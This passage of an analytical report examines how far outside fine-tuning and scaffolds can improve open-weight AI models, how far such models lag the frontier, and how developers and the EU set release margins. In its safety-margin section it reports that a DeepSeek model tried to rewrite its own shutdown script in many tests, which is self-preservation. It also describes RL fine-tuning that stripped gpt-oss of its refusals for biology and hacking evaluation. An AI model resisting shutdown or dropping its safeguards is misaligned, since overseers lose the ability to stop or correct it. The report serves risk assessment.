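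This changes how an estimator should read the 13-point gain from the middle rule. Suppose outsiders add those 13 points to a model that starts at 50, at an even pace over a year. After eight months, a rival of the same size appears, scoring 60. The older model has reached about 59 by then, so its contribution to the floor had grown to 9 points, but the rival's release cuts that to zero. The contribution stays at zero unless the remaining improvements raise the old model above the rival and all of the rival's own derivatives. If half the old recipes' gain carries over to the rival, the rival soon reaches 66.5, while the old model finishes the year at 63.

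Better parent models may also gain more from elaborate scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues argue that basic additions bring diminishing returns as models improve, while complex ones, such as teams of agents with many tools, can bring increasing returns. In that case, an old model falls further behind a newer one even when outsiders apply the same public software to both.

### Unused ability or six months of waiting

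*we are likely in an ai overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that released models have a large amount of unused ability. Its author, who had studied open models at the AI safety company Conjecture, says that most of GPT-3's now-known abilities were unknown when it came out. Companies move on to the next model instead of exploring the current one, so three years from now, better prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolds and ways of choosing answers should get much more out of today's models. If that is right, a model may already have passed a danger threshold even though its test results fall below it.

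Several people disagreed in the comments. One thought the gap had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, because large-scale RL now brings out much of the easily reached ability. Spending vast amounts of computing on each answer might still give a preview of models 6 to 12 months away, but would cost too much to be practical. Another commenter said that scaffold work by the testing organisation METR had gained less than waiting six months for the developers' next round of post-training. METR's 2024 results for GPT-4 fit this, since OpenAI's post-training had added about three times as much as METR's work. The same commenter doubted that the best scaffold available in three years would help more than a six-month wait, but took hidden gains from further training more seriously, since reasoning models had shown that such gains existed.

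New models come out fast enough to make waiting for one attractive. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks that frontier models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every six months. That estimate is for the best models at each date, so it is a weaker guide to what someone with one graphics card gains by waiting.

One commenter suggested asking whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible enhancement. The Qwen models weren't the best of their time, but their history gives a partial answer. In maths, Qwen2.5-32B passed OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out in the same month, and came within about 7 points of DeepSeek-R1. These results support the post. DeepSeek's distilled version had help from a newer and stronger teacher, but RL took the raw model from near zero to 50% without one. In coding, ten months of outside work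 had brought Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to 52.2% by September 2025, still well below the 77.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that month. Claude is probably a much larger model, though.

Waiting for a newer model wasn't always better, either. Between December 2024 and June 2025, outsiders added 27 points to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, far more than its users would have gained by switching to the general-purpose Qwen3. Waiting was better over the next six months or so: GLM-4.7-Flash beat the best June derivative by 11 points, and Devstral-Small-2 beat it by about 20. The large gains on the same parent model came from new training data and reasoning training, while scaffolds played a small part. The commenters' case against hidden ability is therefore strong for scaffolds, but weak for further training when the parent's developer has not yet done much of it.

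Developers of 2026 models usually give them plenty of reasoning training before release. Further reinforcement learning failed to improve DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-weight model, which suggests that outside developers would gain little from giving these models more reasoning training. A new type of training could reopen the gap between released models and their derivatives, as reasoning training did in 2024, but a line fitted to past derivatives would not predict it.

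Unused ability could also be larger on work that no benchmark measures well. One commenter said that many of the mistakes AI agents make when running a shop or using a graphical browser happen because less effort has gone into scaffolds and training for those jobs than for coding. Nobody has a comparable series for such tasks.

Aaron Scher, writing on the same forum, gives an extreme version of the claim, that today's best models could perhaps automate 95% of current AI research tasks if a strong team worked on them for four years with 10% of the original training compute. Scher thinks most people worried about AI risk would call that false, but sees no way to show that it is. Developers move to a new base model in a little under a year and replace their flagship versions every few months, so no team spends four years on one model. Open weights at least make the experiment possible, because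 nobody can withdraw the model halfway through.

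## Comparing an improved open model with the frontier

The capability available to the public can rise while the frontier stays just as far ahead. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before, had reached step 11. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best open-weight result had risen by 6 steps but was still 11.5 steps behind the frontier.

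An outside improvement raises the absolute level whenever the improved model beats everything else at its budget. Its effect on the distance to the frontier also depends on what closed developers do in the meantime.

### The argument that enhancements rarely change a model's standing

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20, but they doubt that this lets a model catch up with others pre-trained on orders of magnitude more compute. They argue that pre-training will remain critical to what a model can do and that some enhancements work better on larger models. Enhancements would therefore make models more capable but rarely change how they compare with each other.

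The argument also depends on the developer of the larger model using the same enhancements. Suppose a closed model has ten times the training compute of an open one, and outsiders find an enhancement equivalent to a fivefold increase in the open model's training compute. The effective ratio falls to 2. If the closed developer adopts the enhancement and gains the same factor, the ratio returns to 10. If the larger model gains a factor of 8 instead, the ratio becomes 10 × 8/5 = 16, and the open model is further behind than before despite having improved.

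How long the closed developer takes to adopt the method therefore matters a lot. Heim and Koessler estimate that frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year, so a fivefold gain that only outsiders had would equal about 14 months of that growth. But outsiders who want to improve the capabilities available to the public have to publish their methods, which closed developers can then read. Outsiders have a harder time learning closed developers' methods.

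Evidence that stronger models gain more from the same addition comes mainly from tests with larger token budgets. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that models from November 2025 made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the typical size, while older models gained less. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found on seven benchmarks that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets. All the models they tested came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and a newer model is not necessarily a larger one, so this supports Heim and Koessler only indirectly.

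A closer test appears in a footnote to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute paired open-weight models with closed ones of similar skill at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it allowed 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks, each open model still matched the same closed ones, as the argument predicts.

### Cases where outsiders reached frontier scores

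Composer 2.5 roughly tied Claude Opus 4.7 on two coding benchmarks, but Cursor used more than five times the parent model's training compute to get there. Heim and Koessler had in mind fine-tuning runs that use around 1% of pre-training compute, and the largest they knew of used 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Composer 2.5 is better evidence that a large training run can start from someone else's weights than that a small one can close the gap with the frontier.

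DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B is harder to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's argument. In January 2025 it beat OpenAI's o1-preview, then four months old, by 28 points on AIME 2024, though it trailed on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. So a cheap enhancement overtook a much more expensive model within months, but in one subject and after OpenAI had released that model's successor, the full o1. Heim and Koessler write about general capability, so their argument offers little reassurance if the danger lies in a single skill.

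Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability. The open model Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on it, about the same as xAI's Grok 4 at 147.4, although Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train. That estimate is speculative, and both scores have error ranges about 10 points wide. K2.5 also came out six and a half months after Grok 4, and better pre-training and data probably account for much of its result.

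The gap between Moonshot's open models and the current frontier barely changed. K2.5 was 6.0 points below GPT-5.2 Pro, OpenAI's latest Pro model when K2.5 appeared. Three months later, Moonshot's K2.6 scored 151.6, which was 3.4 points above K2.5 but 6.1 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. Heim and Koessler seem to be right about the distance to current frontier models but too pessimistic about catching up with older, larger ones.

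### Measuring the distance in days

Points on an index mean little to most people, so researchers often convert the distance into time. If an open model has score *S*, its lag on date *t* is

L(t) = t − T(S)

where T(S) is the date on which a closed model first scored at least *S*.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and counts only closed models that the public could use. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December, 29 days later, it had grown to 93 days, though the model had not become any worse. T(*S*) doesn't change unless *S* does, so an unimproved model falls one day further behind every day. The lag of Amazon's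 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, likewise grew from 175 to 177 days in the two days after its release.

The measured lag therefore depends as much on the date of measurement as on the model. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and the model was 95 days behind the frontier when they came out. About 100 days later, K3.1 Pro replaced it. If no other open model led in between, the best open model's lag rose from 95 days to about 195, averaged 145, and then dropped to 64. Measuring only on release days would give a lag of two or three months, while averaging over all days would give nearly five.

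### What outsiders would have to add

To hold K3.1 Pro's lag at 64 days, outside developers would have to raise its score as fast as closed models' scores had risen 64 days earlier. Closed models' scores rise in steps, but an average gives a rough idea of the pace. Claude Fable 5 had reached 323 by 9 June, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on 3 December. That is 45 points in 177 days, or about a quarter of a point a day.

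At that pace, K3.1 Pro needed about 7 more points by 3 December, to reach a score of 344, and would need about 93 in a year. The pace since September looks faster, at up to a third of a point a day, which would raise the December requirement to about 10 points. Both figures may be too high, because Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 may have scored somewhat above the levels Raschka uses to date them.

A single improvement reduces an open model's lag behind the frontier only temporarily, and holding the lag steady takes continued improvements. Suppose someone had published a derivative of K3.1 Pro on 3 December that scored 15 points higher. At a quarter of a point a day, that gain equals about 59 days, so the lag would have dropped from 93 days to 34. Without further gains, it would have returned to 93 days by the end of January.

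To keep pace with the frontier, outside developers would need to add the equivalent of at least a fourfold increase in training compute every year, if frontier compute keeps growing at the rate Heim and Koessler give. Closed developers also improve their methods, which raises the requirement further. The record of outside work doesn't suggest yearly gains this large in general ability for finished models of 2026, which already include most of the reasoning gain. In practice, the lag shrinks when a developer releases a new open model.

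### Other estimates of the lag

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is an average over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model counts as matching the closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated resamplings of the benchmark data, which is a generous rule. If its estimated score has to be strictly higher, the average lag is six months. The score gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. An earlier Epoch AI study found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

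For cyber tasks, AISI found that recent open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The low and high ends of the new range come from different tests of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks such as The Last Ones, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

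AISI does not name the scaffold in that article. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI describe its set-up for closed models on The Last Ones as a standard ReAct-style agent with the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It did not focus on finding the best possible scaffold for either group, so an outsider's improvement could shorten the lag only if it helped the open models more than the closed ones.

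The measured gap also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but overall only with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 on the public SWE-bench Verified, against 87.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one language to another, it scored 41.7 against 60.7. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern, with open models lagging about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones. A derivative tuned to raise its public scores will therefore look closer to the frontier than it is.

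The table compares these estimates with three others: CAISI's result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and two later findings by Epoch AI.

| Source | Model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | general index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | general index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |
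| Epoch AI | best open model each day, January–May 2026 | general index | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | overall | about 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | overall | about 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | open models, September 2026 | furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | open models | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
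| *How far behind are open models?* | open models | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The shortest lags come from general indexes and the longest from private tests. The 64-day lag for K3.1 Pro comes from a different index than Epoch AI's May estimate, and from the most favourable day, so it does not show that the lag has halved since May.

### Releases or the improved floor

Nearly all these figures describe models as their developers released them. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because it considered them likely leaders. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them at 8 bits with Z.ai's recommended settings. It did not test a version with the safeguards removed. Raschka measures major releases from the day their weights became public.

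Epoch AI's data includes some outsiders' derivatives from 2023, such as Stable Beluga 2, which Stability AI made from Meta's Llama 2. It scores 116.3 on the ECI, compared with 113.1 for Llama 2-70B and 126.0 for the first GPT-4. The error ranges overlap, so the improvement over Llama 2-70B may not be real. If it is, Stable Beluga 2 closed about a quarter of the gap to GPT-4 within days of Llama 2's release. The leading open-weight models that Epoch AI lists for 2026, such as Kimi K2.6, are developers' own releases.

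To correct a measured lag for outside work, an estimator would subtract

gain from outside work / rate at which the frontier rises

OpenAI's ECI score rose from 150.0 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 158.2 with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, about a point a month. At that rate, a gain like Stable Beluga's would shorten the lag by three months, but a gain of that size is now unlikely because Llama 2 had far less post-training than a 2026 release. Outside work probably shortens the lag by weeks for the largest open models, which few outsiders can train. It could shorten the lag by months for models that run on one graphics card, where outsiders do most of their work. These estimates are guesses, because no study has scored the best public derivative and scaffold at each budget on one of these indexes.

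### Which measure answers which question

A model's absolute performance matters most for what a lone user can do with it. K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one run out of ten, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. If real networks were as weak as the simulated one, an attacker with a foothold in ten of them could expect to take over one, however good the closed models were. Most real companies would be harder targets, because the simulated network has no active defenders and no response to security alerts. On ExploitBench, K3 did not gain full control of the program in any of 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20.

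A malicious user may also have no access to frontier capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI tested the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers get them switched on. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing exploits. The open model can therefore be the best one available to a malicious user, even if it is half a year behind the frontier.

The absolute measure should also include price. By AISI's estimates, one run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker who can start again could buy about 70 runs with it for the price of one with Opus. For a similar reason, McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across the whole range of budgets. Scores at low budgets show what poorly funded misusers could do, and scores at high budgets show what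 a well-funded group could do.

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, during which people with the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. Defenders are in time if they can find a flaw, repair it and install the repair within the lag. Four to seven months is enough for a well-run company to update its software, though perhaps not for a hospital with old equipment. Outside improvements that shorten the lag leave defenders less time. The preparation time can be longer than the lag, because closed developers sometimes give selected organisations models that never go on sale.

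A long lead over open models doesn't help defenders against every attack. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written attacks on Firefox from fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The attacks covered six versions, needed a single click from the victim and cost about $1,000 apiece. An attacker learns of the flaw from the fix, so the attack depends on GLM-5.3 writing the exploit in the days before the update arrives. A more capable closed model would help Firefox's developers only if it helped them ship updates sooner.

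Many defenders don't have access to frontier models. According to ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack*, only a few hundred approved organisations can use the most cyber-capable American models, and most states and companies may have to build their defences on open ones. Hugging Face's staff had to use an open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack on their own systems. Improvements to open models help both these defenders and their attackers. The defenders benefit from the frontier's lead mainly when organisations with better models fix software that everyone uses.

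## Setting a safety margin and applying compute rules

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to judge whether the model could become dangerous in other people's hands. To do this, the developer needs a danger level, such as a score on a test of hacking skill above which it would not want everyone to have the model, and a forecast of how much outsiders could raise the model's score. The safety margin is the gap the developer keeps between the model's measured score and the danger level to allow for that increase.

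### What the tests should include

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available, then treating the result as a lower bound. They suggest restricting release at a level of ability below the one that causes concern. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks.

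The 10% rule leaves a smaller safety margin than it seems to. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, someone who can check the results and start again has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. On such tasks, the margin mostly covers repeated attempts, which anyone can already make, and leaves little for techniques not yet invented.

Testers also have more methods to try on an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning, direct edits to the weights, pruning, quantization, distillation and merging, among others. They consider testing after hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before release, and say it gives a tighter upper bound on the worst case than ordinary questioning does. Calling this an upper bound overstates it, because someone else may always find a better modification than the testers did. Testers can't try everything, Casper and colleagues explain,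 because even a single fine-tuning attack can vary in its learning rate, length, algorithm and data, and the choice of data alone makes a large difference.

### Why a closed model needs less margin

The developer of a closed model can watch what customers send and receive, limit how often they use the model and switch off features. Davidson and colleagues argue that this reduces the need for a margin, which then only has to last until the developer next tests the model and acts on the result. A margin for open weights has to last as long as people find the copies useful.

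Safeguards that run on the developer's servers aren't included with the weights either. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

A closed model still needs some safety margin, since its developer may overlook misuse or someone may steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that attackers may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

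### A margin in numbers

Suppose testers have applied every enhancement they know, and the model gains *s* points on the dangerous test for each tenfold increase in training compute. If they expect later techniques to have a combined compute-equivalent gain of *G*, the margin in points is

M = s · log₁₀(G) + e

where *e* allows for error in the test. On a test of 500 problems, *e* is about 4 points, or twice the standard error. The table uses a danger level of 70, 15 points per tenfold increase, and three forecasts of the gains over the next year.

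| Forecast | G | Margin for later gains | Margin with test error | Highest score for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 9 | 13 | 57 |
| Middle | 7 | 13 | 17 | 53 |
| High | 12 | 16 | 20 | 50 |

With the middle margin of 17 points, the developer would treat the model as if it had taken about 14 times as much compute to train (10^(17/15) ≈ 14).

Now suppose the model is closed. Its developer tests it every three months and needs another month to act on a bad result, so the margin has to cover four months of gains. At an even pace of sevenfold a year, four months of gains is a factor of 7^(1/3), or about 1.9, which adds about 4 points. Adding 4 points for test error makes the margin 8 points, so the developer could offer the model at a score of up to 62.

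The open model's margin covers only one year. If gains continued at the same pace for a second year, the margin would have to grow by another 13 points. But gains on a single set of weights usually slow down, and a newer public model may have overtaken the old one by then.

The developer should also set a date to test again. Six months would suit this example, because the forecast gain by then is about 6 points. If the best public derivative and scaffold have added 12 points instead, the developer can warn defenders and use a wider margin for its next release, though it can't recall the model. A new kind of training, such as the reasoning training that appeared in 2024, would be a reason to test sooner.

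### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-documented attempt at such a test is in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good RL software and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

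They first used RL to reward the model for complying with harmful requests. Its refusals fell to almost zero, and it kept its general ability. They then trained it on biology problems, with access to a web browser, and on 264 hacking exercises, with access to a command line.

Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The released version scored zero on one set of written questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser.

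The training made little difference in hacking. Scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses in agent skills, such as poor use of time and tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss heavily in such skills before release, so this fits the pattern of further training adding little to a finished model. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions and choosing the best of several actions added no more than 4 points.

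The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a copy of some software, but would probably be noticed on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that, before release, the company asked whether hostile fine-tuning could bring the model up to "High", the level in OpenAI's own framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. An internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

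How much margin this left is less clear. In hacking, OpenAI had judged even its best models to be well below High, so the margin was probably wide. In biology, it had judged o3 to be below High, but it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, released a month before gpt-oss, as High. A model that roughly matches o3 may therefore have had little room left. The test also used the methods of August 2025, so any gain from later methods would reduce the margin.

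Casper and colleagues want developers to test the full range of modifications, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Wallace and colleagues concede much of this, noting that their training sets were small, their scaffolds had no sub-agents, and they did not put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the pre-training data.

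Their reply is strongest on the comparison with other open models. They did not fine-tune those models, which gave gpt-oss an advantage, so the true difference was probably smaller than they measured. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) also describes DeepSeek's R1 and Kimi K2 as comparable to gpt-oss on a test of practical biological knowledge.

But a small difference from existing models doesn't make a release safe. If the danger level is 70 and the best open model scores 58, four developers could each publish a model 3 points better than the last. Each could truthfully say that its own release added little, but the fourth model would reach 70. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering absolute risk.

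### Two developers in 2026

Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines, an American company, has now reported such a study for its Inkling models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says the company also ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It adds that staying behind the most dangerous models is not enough, because a model that is easier to customise or use could also do harm. The company says it considered this before release.

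DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company now approves hosted services and open weights separately. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, reports that it tests any model planned for open release a second time with the hosting safeguards off. It assigns each model a tier in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes the tiers:

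- **L1**: the model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may release it once it passes the safety tests.
- **L2**: it matches or beats the best open-weight model but not the closed frontier. Release requires further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee.
- **L3**: it matches or beats the frontier. DeepSeek may release the weights only if its evaluation shows, on record, a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

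The extra analysis at L2 partly addresses the problem of many small steps, because it compares the model with fixed red lines as well as with its rivals. Neither report specifies how large the L3 margin must be or mentions hostile fine-tuning, so the tests may understate what outsiders could do with the weights. The committee's members come from DeepSeek's own teams, with outside experts invited when necessary. 刘 adds that it remains to be seen whether companies will keep such promises when doing so conflicts with their commercial interests.

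### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model but does not say when someone who modifies the model after release becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects a change of that size to alter the model significantly, in ways that the original developer could not have foreseen.

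If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, it uses a fixed limit of a third of 10^25 operations for a model classed as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for any other. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% of peak speed, reaching these limits would cost about $4.6 million and $46,000.

The table applies the rule to three derivatives from earlier sections. For the first two it uses the lower fixed limit, and for Composer 2 it uses the earlier rough estimate of the compute behind Kimi K2.5.

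| Modification | Compute added | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-32B, 7 GPU-hours | about 10^19 | 3.3 × 10^22 | over 3,000 times below |
| SERA, $2,987 including data | at most 2 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^22 | about 15 times below |
| Composer 2 | about 1.8 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 | about 9 times above |

A scaffold adds no training compute, so it cannot reach the limit. Even a hostile fine-tuning run like OpenAI's could stay below it, because $1 million buys about 7 × 10^23 operations, roughly a fifth of the fixed limit for a model with systemic risk.

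The rule also would not apply to a chain of small changes. If five developers in turn each added a fifth of the compute used to train the model they received, total compute would grow to about 2.5 times the original, but none of them would pass the one-third threshold.

The rule also doesn't cover someone who privately fine-tunes a model for a crime, because it applies to providers, the people or companies that place a model on the EU market. It mainly makes large companies document their changes. Their duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data and a copyright policy. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the new model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

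The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and calls the rule forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances" and presents this as a benefit to developers. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 but expects to try talks with companies first.

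The rule could also apply to some modifications below the one-third figure, which the guidelines call an indicative criterion. The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, this is a case-by-case judgement. A fine-tune that used little compute but greatly improved a dangerous ability might therefore fall under the rule. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

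Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of compute thresholds. They argue that nobody has shown how its compute relates to capability, that it adds little to the total, and that regulators could not keep re-measuring a model that many people modify. The second reason no longer holds for companies like Cursor, but the other two still apply to small runs. They would use a threshold as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then use capability tests to decide what the developer must do.

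### Other ways to close the gap

Lowering the limit would not solve the problem. The Commission would have to cut the lower fixed limit more than 3,000-fold to include s1-32B, and that would probably classify many hobbyists as providers and still miss every scaffold. Davidson and colleagues conclude that governance has to cover enhancements and deployment as well as training.

Wider margins would cover cheap improvements, but they would also delay releases. Heim and Koessler put the growth of frontier training compute at about fourfold a year, so a sevenfold allowance for later gains equals about 17 months of that growth. A developer that kept to it would hold back a model for roughly that long after first being able to build it, unless better defences had raised the level at which models become dangerous. The delay would affect researchers, small companies and defenders as well as criminals,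 and it would prevent little harm if a rival published an equally capable model in the meantime.

The margin restricts releases much more if it has to cover everything that might be discovered. The 2024 forecast by Lifland and colleagues put the total gain from enhancements at a factor of about 45,000. In the worked example, that would mean a margin of 70 points, and the developer could release only a model that scored zero. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues, on the other side, that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake when nobody can undo a release. It calls for safety assurances only for powerful models, which would exempt most of the files on Hugging Face.

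Staged release lets a developer measure some of what it would otherwise have to guess. Thinking Machines proposes starting with monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, then widening access as the evidence allows. Hosted fine-tuning would be especially useful for setting a margin, because the developer could see how much customers added in the first few months while it could still withdraw the model. It would learn less about hostile changes, which people are unlikely to try on a monitored service.

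Developers can also make dangerous skills harder to add. The Singapore Consensus cites an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which filtering hazardous biology out of the pre-training data made a model over ten times more resistant to learning it through fine-tuning than safeguards added afterwards did. OpenAI roughly halved the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no substantial effect on its scores, so partial filtering may not be enough. Filtering is also less likely to work for hacking, which relies on the same skills as ordinary programming.

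After release, someone has to monitor modified versions of the model. The developer or a public institute could test the best ones on a fixed schedule. This would catch improvements that took too little compute to trigger the compute rule, provided their makers published them. Rules on use apply regardless of how much compute went into the modification. They can restrain a business that sells a modified model, but they do much less about someone running a private copy at home, because nobody monitors that use.

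For most models, it seems reasonable to base the margin on the gains that outsiders have recently added to similar models, and to set a fixed date for retesting. A margin for unknown breakthroughs has no natural limit. For a model near the danger level, staged access is the better protection, because the developer can still reverse its decision. Once the weights are public, the only responses left to an unexpected gain are defences and rules on use.
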